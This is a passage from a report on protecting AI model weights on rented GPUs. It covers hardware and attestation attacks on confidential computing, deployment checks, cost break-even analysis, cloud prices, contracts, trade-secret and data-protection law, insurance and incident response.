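Similar attacks have become cheaper. In 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, a device that costs less than 50 euros and extracts data from servers with older DDR4 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a $159 device for current DDR5 memory. It drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old data and treats it as current. The encryption does not reveal this, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

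On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the missing writes to switch a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode that let the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a legitimate one, so the processor signed a false report. An attacker can install the device in minutes and run the rest of the attack from software.

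Two other attacks reported in 2026 require no device in the customer's server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a customer's encrypted connection to a compromised machine while the customer verifies the attestation report of a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other products.

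### The GA100 voltage glitch

In November 2026, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) described a hardware attack on the GA100, the chip used in the A100. Kate disturbed the chip's supply voltage and made it blow fuses of Kate's choosing. NVIDIA uses these fuses to set which features each product has. The attack turned an 8 GB cryptocurrency mining card into the equivalent of an 80 GB A100, with more computing units than the retail version and working links between cards. Although it altered the hardware, it was not another break of attestation.

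This unlocked features on a card that Kate owned. It did not forge attestation, and GPU confidential computing began only with the next generation, Hopper. But newer chips also store their identity keys in fuses, so the result is a reason to test them. The attack on AMD's Milan extracted the chip's secret through a flaw in the circuit that controls access to the fuses.

### When physical access is out of scope

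Intel (2025) replied to TEE.fail that its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out a fix. NVIDIA's white paper, by contrast, includes among its goals preventing interposers on memory and on the connection to the GPU from leaking data or code. But NVIDIA depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption for the virtual machine's memory, so it cannot meet that goal alone.

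Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel's earlier version for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents from a large provider with guarded data centers and mainly fears hackers, other tenants or remote administrators, because none of them can easily attach a device to a particular server. It is much less reassuring for a company that rents on a marketplace where anyone can offer a GPU. The GPU's owner controls the software, can take their time opening the machine and needs only $159 of parts for the attack. Attestation alone is not a good enough reason to send valuable weights to such a machine.

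Some risk remains even when the building is guarded. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access. A frontier laboratory has to take all three seriously, since a state might want its model.

A customer can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. The customer will then reject reports signed with a key stolen from any other processor. Chuang and colleagues say that several services have begun to check processors' location or identity.

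### Checking that a deployment is protected

A provider's description of a product as "confidential" may cover only part of the system. These checks show what is actually in force:

1. Both the virtual machine and the GPU must be in confidential mode. A confidential virtual machine with an ordinary GPU leaves the weights readable on the card, and an A100 has no such mode. On a GPU that does, the setting takes effect only after a reset.

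2. The GPU should not be in its developer mode, which keeps the encryption but switches the performance counters back on.

3. The company, or someone it trusts outside the provider, should verify the reports. A green tick on the provider's own dashboard is not attestation.

4. The verifier must compare the virtual machine's fingerprint with the exact software the company approved. A valid signature shows only that genuine hardware signed the report, and that hardware may be running a stranger's program.

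5. Each report should include a random number that the key server has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The server should also check for revoked certificates and outdated firmware, and accept only listed processors.

6. The decryption key must not be in the virtual machine's disk image or the provider's storage. If the model can start without contacting the key server, the reports protect nothing.

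7. Every route out of the protected environment needs its own encryption. This includes traffic between servers, cached context moved to a storage pool, and logs that contain prompts. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the links between GPUs remain unencrypted whatever the customer does.

8. Nobody at the provider should have an account inside the virtual machine, and no management program there should accept the provider's commands.

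The company can test most of this using a worthless file in place of the weights. It can start the same job once with the GPU's confidential mode off and once with a slightly altered disk image. The key server should withhold the key both times. If it sends the key either time, the real model would also have gone to an unprotected machine.

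## Choosing between shared, dedicated and protected GPUs

A company can rent part of a GPU, a whole GPU that no other tenant uses, or a whole GPU in confidential mode, which is meant to shut out the provider as well. None of these prevents theft by the company's own staff or by an intruder who has their passwords. Whether the extra protection is worth its price depends on how likely a theft is without it and how much the company would lose.

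### The break-even rule

Separation is worth buying when

extra yearly cost < fall in the yearly probability of a breach × loss from a breach.

Suppose a protected setup costs $50,000 more a year and a breach would cost $5 million (both figures are invented). The extra yearly cost is 1% of the cost of a breach, so the setup saves money only if it lowers the yearly probability of a breach by more than one percentage point. Lowering it from 1.5% to 0.5% would just break even. If the probability starts at 0.8%, even perfect protection would cost more than it saves.

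The probability is the hardest part to estimate, because there are too few known cases to count. A company can at least try several values:

| Fall in yearly probability | Expected saving on a $5 million loss | Worth $50,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $5,000 | No |
| 0.5 percentage points | $25,000 | No |
| 1 percentage point | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| 3 percentage points | $150,000 | Yes |

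If the company thinks 0.1, 0.5 and 3 points are equally likely, they average 1.2 points and the expected saving is $60,000. It should buy the protection, even though two of the three guesses are too low to justify the price. The highest guess therefore deserves the most scrutiny. If the company guessed 3 points because it worried about other customers sharing its card, and the provider confirms in writing that there are none, the other two guesses average 0.3 points and the protection is worth only $15,000 a year.

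The rule also treats a $5 million loss as a hundred times as bad as a $50,000 one. A company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss has good reason to pay more than the break-even price, or to buy insurance.

### Current prices

Whole workstation cards are cheap to rent. *NVIDIA RTX A6000 rental price per hour* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026) lists the card from $0.49 an hour in June. The cloud company Runpod rents H100s at two prices. According to *RunPod GPU rental pricing* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026), the more expensive machines are in vetted data centers, while the cheaper ones belong to third-party hosts.

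In Microsoft Azure's East US 2 region, a confidential virtual machine with one H100 (CloudPrice, *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*) costs the same as an ordinary one (CloudPrice, *Standard NC40ads H100 v5*). Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists $0.98 an hour for each confidential H100, plus small charges for processors and memory. That is too low to be the rent for an H100, so it is presumably a surcharge.

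| One card | Per hour | Per year of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000, whole card | $0.49 | $4,292 |
| H100 PCIe at Runpod, third-party host | From $1.99 | $17,432 |
| H100 PCIe at Runpod, vetted data center | $2.89 | $25,316 |
| H100 on Azure, ordinary | $6.98 | $61,145 |
| H100 on Azure, confidential | $6.98 | $61,145 |
| Google's charge for confidential mode on an H100 | $0.98 | $8,582 |

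These are list prices from spring and summer 2026, and they vary by region. Azure's confidential machine, for example, costs $7.89 an hour in Central US. Even when hourly prices are equal, confidential mode can cost more because it reduces throughput. The measured loss on an H100 was 11.5–20.2%, so a fully loaded service would need 13–25% more cards. That adds about $7,900 to $15,500 a year for each Azure card it already rents. A service that leaves its card partly idle may not need any more.

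A whole A6000 costs $4,292 a year, so moving from a shared A6000 to a whole one adds at most that much to the annual cost.

### Three buyers

| Buyer | Likeliest exposure | First measures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory with its own or reserved clusters | Dishonest staff, stolen passwords, an intruder on the host | Fewer people with access and fewer copies; limits on outgoing data; confidential mode for serving | Insiders with legitimate access; physical attacks; training without encryption |
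| Company fine-tuning a model on rented workstation cards | Strangers on a shared card; on a whole card, stolen passwords | A whole card in its own virtual machine; ECC; placeholders for client data | The provider's administrators; hypervisor flaws; malicious packages |
| Cloud provider selling shared cards | A customer who reaches others through a driver flaw or flipped bits | No strangers together on GDDR6 cards; ECC and IOMMU on; separate virtual machines; fast driver updates | Flaws nobody has published; its own staff |

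**The company on rented cards.** The hypothetical contract-review company would lose about $5.12 million if its model and its clients' contracts leaked together. Moving from a shared A6000 to a whole card breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a theft by 0.084 percentage points, or about one in 1,200. *GPUThor* can take over an A6000 in about a minute when ECC is off, so the company should rent the whole card unless it trusts everyone it would share with.

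Confidential mode is harder to justify for this company. The A6000 doesn't offer it, so the company would have to switch to a GPU such as Azure's confidential H100, which costs $56,853 more a year. The switch breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of theft by 1.1 percentage points, so the company would have to expect an administrator or an intruder on the host to steal its data more than once in ninety years.

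Reducing the loss from a theft may be a better option. If replacing names and prices with placeholders before training cut the clients' claims from $5 million to $500,000, the total loss would fall to $620,000. Confidential mode would then need to lower the probability of theft by 9.2 percentage points to pay for itself. Placeholders also help against thieves who get the data by means other than the GPU.

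Some savings don't justify the added risk. Renting an H100 PCIe from a third-party host on Runpod saves $7,884 a year, but the machine's owner can read its memory. If a theft would cost $5.12 million, the discount is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly probability of that loss by less than 0.15 percentage points. Consumer cards without ECC need particular care because they lack the usual protection. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports the researchers' warning that *GPUBreach* is "completely unmitigated" on such cards.

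Bit flips caused by other tenants matter little to a frontier laboratory that has a whole cluster of HBM cards to itself. It mainly has to decide where confidential mode is worth the lost speed. If it spends $500 million a year on hardware for serving users, the 3% slowdown measured on eight B200s would require about $15 million more hardware a year. Given the $900 million loss estimated earlier for the hypothetical laboratory, that spending would break even if confidential mode cut the annual probability of theft by about 1.7 percentage points.

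Training is more expensive to protect. On a hypothetical $1 billion training cluster, losing 10–13% of throughput costs $111 to $149 million a year, so protection breaks even only if it cuts the annual chance of theft by 12 to 17 percentage points. Lost profit alone is unlikely to justify that expense. If the laboratory or a government also counted harm to the public and put the total cost of a theft at $10 billion, protection would break even at a reduction of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

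A laboratory that encrypts only its serving cluster leaves its newest model exposed, because an unreleased model is on the training cluster. Strict limits on access and outgoing data matter most on the training cluster. A laboratory that reserves its cluster from a cloud company should also find out which of that company's staff can log in to the hosts.

A cloud provider could protect its customers by giving each one a whole card, but The Next Web points out that this conflicts with selling shared GPU time by the hour. If four customers each pay $0.16 an hour for a quarter of an A6000, the card earns $0.64 an hour, compared with $0.49 from one customer renting the whole card. Over a year of continuous rental, sharing brings in $1,314 more per card, or $1.3 million for 1,000 cards.

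If a publicized theft would cost the provider $20 million in lost business, ending the sharing breaks even at 6.6 points. If the provider also had to pay $100 million for its customers' losses, the break-even figure would fall to 1.1 points. A provider that doesn't bear those losses may therefore keep sharing cards even when separation would benefit its customers by more than it costs.

Repeated crashes during a training run may also cost the customer far more than the provider. *GPUThor* can put a card with ECC out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, but at A6000 prices the provider loses only $2.70 in rent for that time.

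For providers that continue to share cards, time-sliced vGPUs are a better choice than time-sliced containers. The *GPUBreach* method needs Unified Virtual Memory, a feature that lets programs use GPU and host memory as one pool. Lin and colleagues write that this feature is off when several vGPUs take turns on one card, so their attack doesn't work there. It does work under MPS, and whether it works under MIG is unknown. However, corrupting a neighbor's weights does not require Unified Virtual Memory.

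### Contracts and liability

Cloud companies share responsibility for security with their customers. AWS's shared responsibility model makes AWS responsible for the infrastructure and the customer for its data, access rights and settings. Protecting GPU memory involves both parties. A customer who rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU often installs the driver and has to update it. On a managed container service, the provider installs and updates the driver, and the customer may not be able to see which version is running.

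When the provider is at fault, its contract usually limits how much it must pay. AWS's standard Customer Agreement caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous twelve months. It also excludes lost profits and the value of the customer's content, which would include model weights. Google Cloud's standard terms have a similar twelve-month cap. Under such a cap, a customer renting one A6000 at $0.49 an hour could recover at most $4,292, less than a thousandth of the contract-review company's loss.

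Large customers can negotiate the contract, and the most valuable change is probably a higher cap on the provider's liability for breaches of confidentiality. The contract can also specify how GPUs are shared and how long the provider keeps its records, require ECC, and set a deadline for reporting incidents. A small customer usually has to accept the standard terms, but it can still cap its liability to its own clients.

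### Trade-secret law

A company that knows who stole its weights may be able to sue, but the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". If the company fine-tuned a public model, only what it added is secret, since anyone can download the rest.

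It is uncertain how courts will apply this to GPU memory, but the American case *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970) is a useful guide. Photographers had flown over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant to record a secret process. The appeals court ruled that DuPont didn't have to put a roof over the building site, and that owners need not guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable" methods of espionage.

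Reading GPU memory may be undetectable, but companies can now be expected to anticipate it. NVIDIA has told customers since July 2025 to turn on ECC, so a company that left it off on a card it shared with strangers would find it harder to argue that its measures were reasonable. Companies should keep the provider's written answers, records of their own settings and a list of who had access to the weights, because a court may ask for them years later.

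### Personal data

If the memory held personal data, the company may have to report a breach even when the model has little value. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that controls personal data to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

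A company that processes data for its clients, as a contract-review service usually does, must tell them about a breach without undue delay. The clients then decide whether to notify the authorities. According to ThreatRoundup, NHN Cloud informed the Korea Internet & Security Agency after its breach and began sending separate leak notices to affected customers.

Article 34 requires a company to tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high, unless encryption has made the data unreadable to the intruder. The exception doesn't apply just because the disk was encrypted if the intruder read the decrypted copy in GPU memory.

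The deadline is hard to apply to a theft that leaves no trace. The European Data Protection Board considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A company that finds an intruder on the host may reach that point quickly. A rise in ECC errors alone probably isn't enough to establish that certainty, but it calls for a prompt investigation. American rules vary by state. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents within 30 days, but only for certain kinds of personal information.

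### Insurance

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, breach notices, lawyers and claims from other people. Many policies exclude the value of the insured company's trade secrets. The contract-review company could therefore insure much of its $5 million in client claims but perhaps not the $120,000 its model is worth. A frontier laboratory would bear most of its $900 million loss itself.

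A company can lose its insurance if it misstates its security measures on the application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a policy, saying the customer, International Control Services, had misstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel it. Before a company tells its insurer that it uses dedicated or encrypted GPUs, it should check that this is true of every machine with sensitive data.

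### Responding to a suspected exposure

A company will seldom find proof that someone copied its model, because reading memory doesn't change the weights and normally isn't logged. Even if the attacker altered a page table to gain access, the table disappears when the attacker's program ends. The company should therefore base its response on what the attacker could have reached.

1. **Isolate the host.** Cut its network connections but leave it switched on. Move the service to a different machine, since another card in the same server may be just as exposed.

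2. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the GPU's error counts, the driver and system logs, the container images and the record of who started each program. Copy the virtual machine's memory if possible. Do this before anyone resets the GPU, because a reset clears its memory. A customer on a rented card should ask the provider in writing to keep its records of who else used the card and where they sent data. Only the provider has these, and it may delete them on a schedule.

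3. **Replace the keys.** Use a clean machine to replace every password and key that the host could read, and revoke the old ones. If the company does this before isolating the host, the intruder may simply copy the new keys. The service through which a customer rents its GPU can leak keys too. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports 16 days of unauthorized activity at Brev, through which customers get access to GPU machines. The investigation found no evidence that anyone had misused the login keys, but customers had good reason to replace them anyway.

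4. **Check the weights against stored hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one bit gives a different hash. The company should store it on a separate system when training ends. Hashing the file on disk does not check the copy in GPU memory. To check that copy, the company has to read the weights back and compare them with the same model loaded on a clean machine, because serving software may rearrange or convert them. A match rules out altered weights, but not theft or altered library code.

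5. **Review outgoing traffic.** Search back to the earliest date the intruder could have arrived, and look for slow transfers as well as large ones. Only the provider's records could show a theft by another tenant.

6. **Notify.** Call the insurer early, because some policies require its consent before the company hires investigators. Then tell the provider, the clients and the authorities as the contracts and laws require. The first notice can say that the investigation is continuing.

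The company should rebuild the host from a clean copy before using it again, because an intruder with root access could have left malware that survives a restart.

### Bounties and default settings

Google paid the researchers $600 for *GPUBreach*. The German technology site heise notes that serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser can earn up to $43,000, and concludes that Google doesn't consider the danger particularly high.

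Other rewards suggest a different explanation. SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* describes an attack on ordinary processors for which Google paid about $150,000. On a Google Cloud server reserved for the test, researchers stole a secret key from another virtual machine in an average of 14.2 hours. According to VPN Central's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability*, Google also paid a researcher who found a way to run code inside its production systems. Both attacks worked on Google's infrastructure, whereas the *GPUBreach* team caused its bit flips on its own RTX A6000, a model that is not on Google Cloud's published list of GPUs. NVIDIA was also responsible for fixing the driver flaws the team used.

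The $600 reward is therefore a poor measure of the danger to someone who shares an A6000 at another provider. Rewards also follow fixed scales. NVIDIA, for example, pays at most $15,000 for a flaw in its products, however much its customers could lose.

The researchers' statements can overstate the risk. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* quotes Saileshwar, the team's leader, as saying that *GPUBreach* "affects every GPU user", although the team saw real bit flips on only one of its three GPUs.

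Default settings are better evidence of what providers have done. Saileshwar said in July 2025 that AWS already had a defense that stopped *GPUHammer*. But Lin and colleagues still found A6000s with ECC off by default after reporting *GPUBreach* to three large cloud companies. Lin and colleagues reported *GPUThor* to NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, almost four months before it became public, and told the same three companies. Smaller providers may not have had that warning.

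A provider may leave ECC off to offer more memory and speed, so the setting is no evidence that its customers are safe. Switching ECC on protects customers against the older attacks but doesn't mean that anyone has attacked them. Prices are also ambiguous, since Azure may charge nothing extra for confidential mode either because few customers would pay for it or because Microsoft wants more of them to use it.
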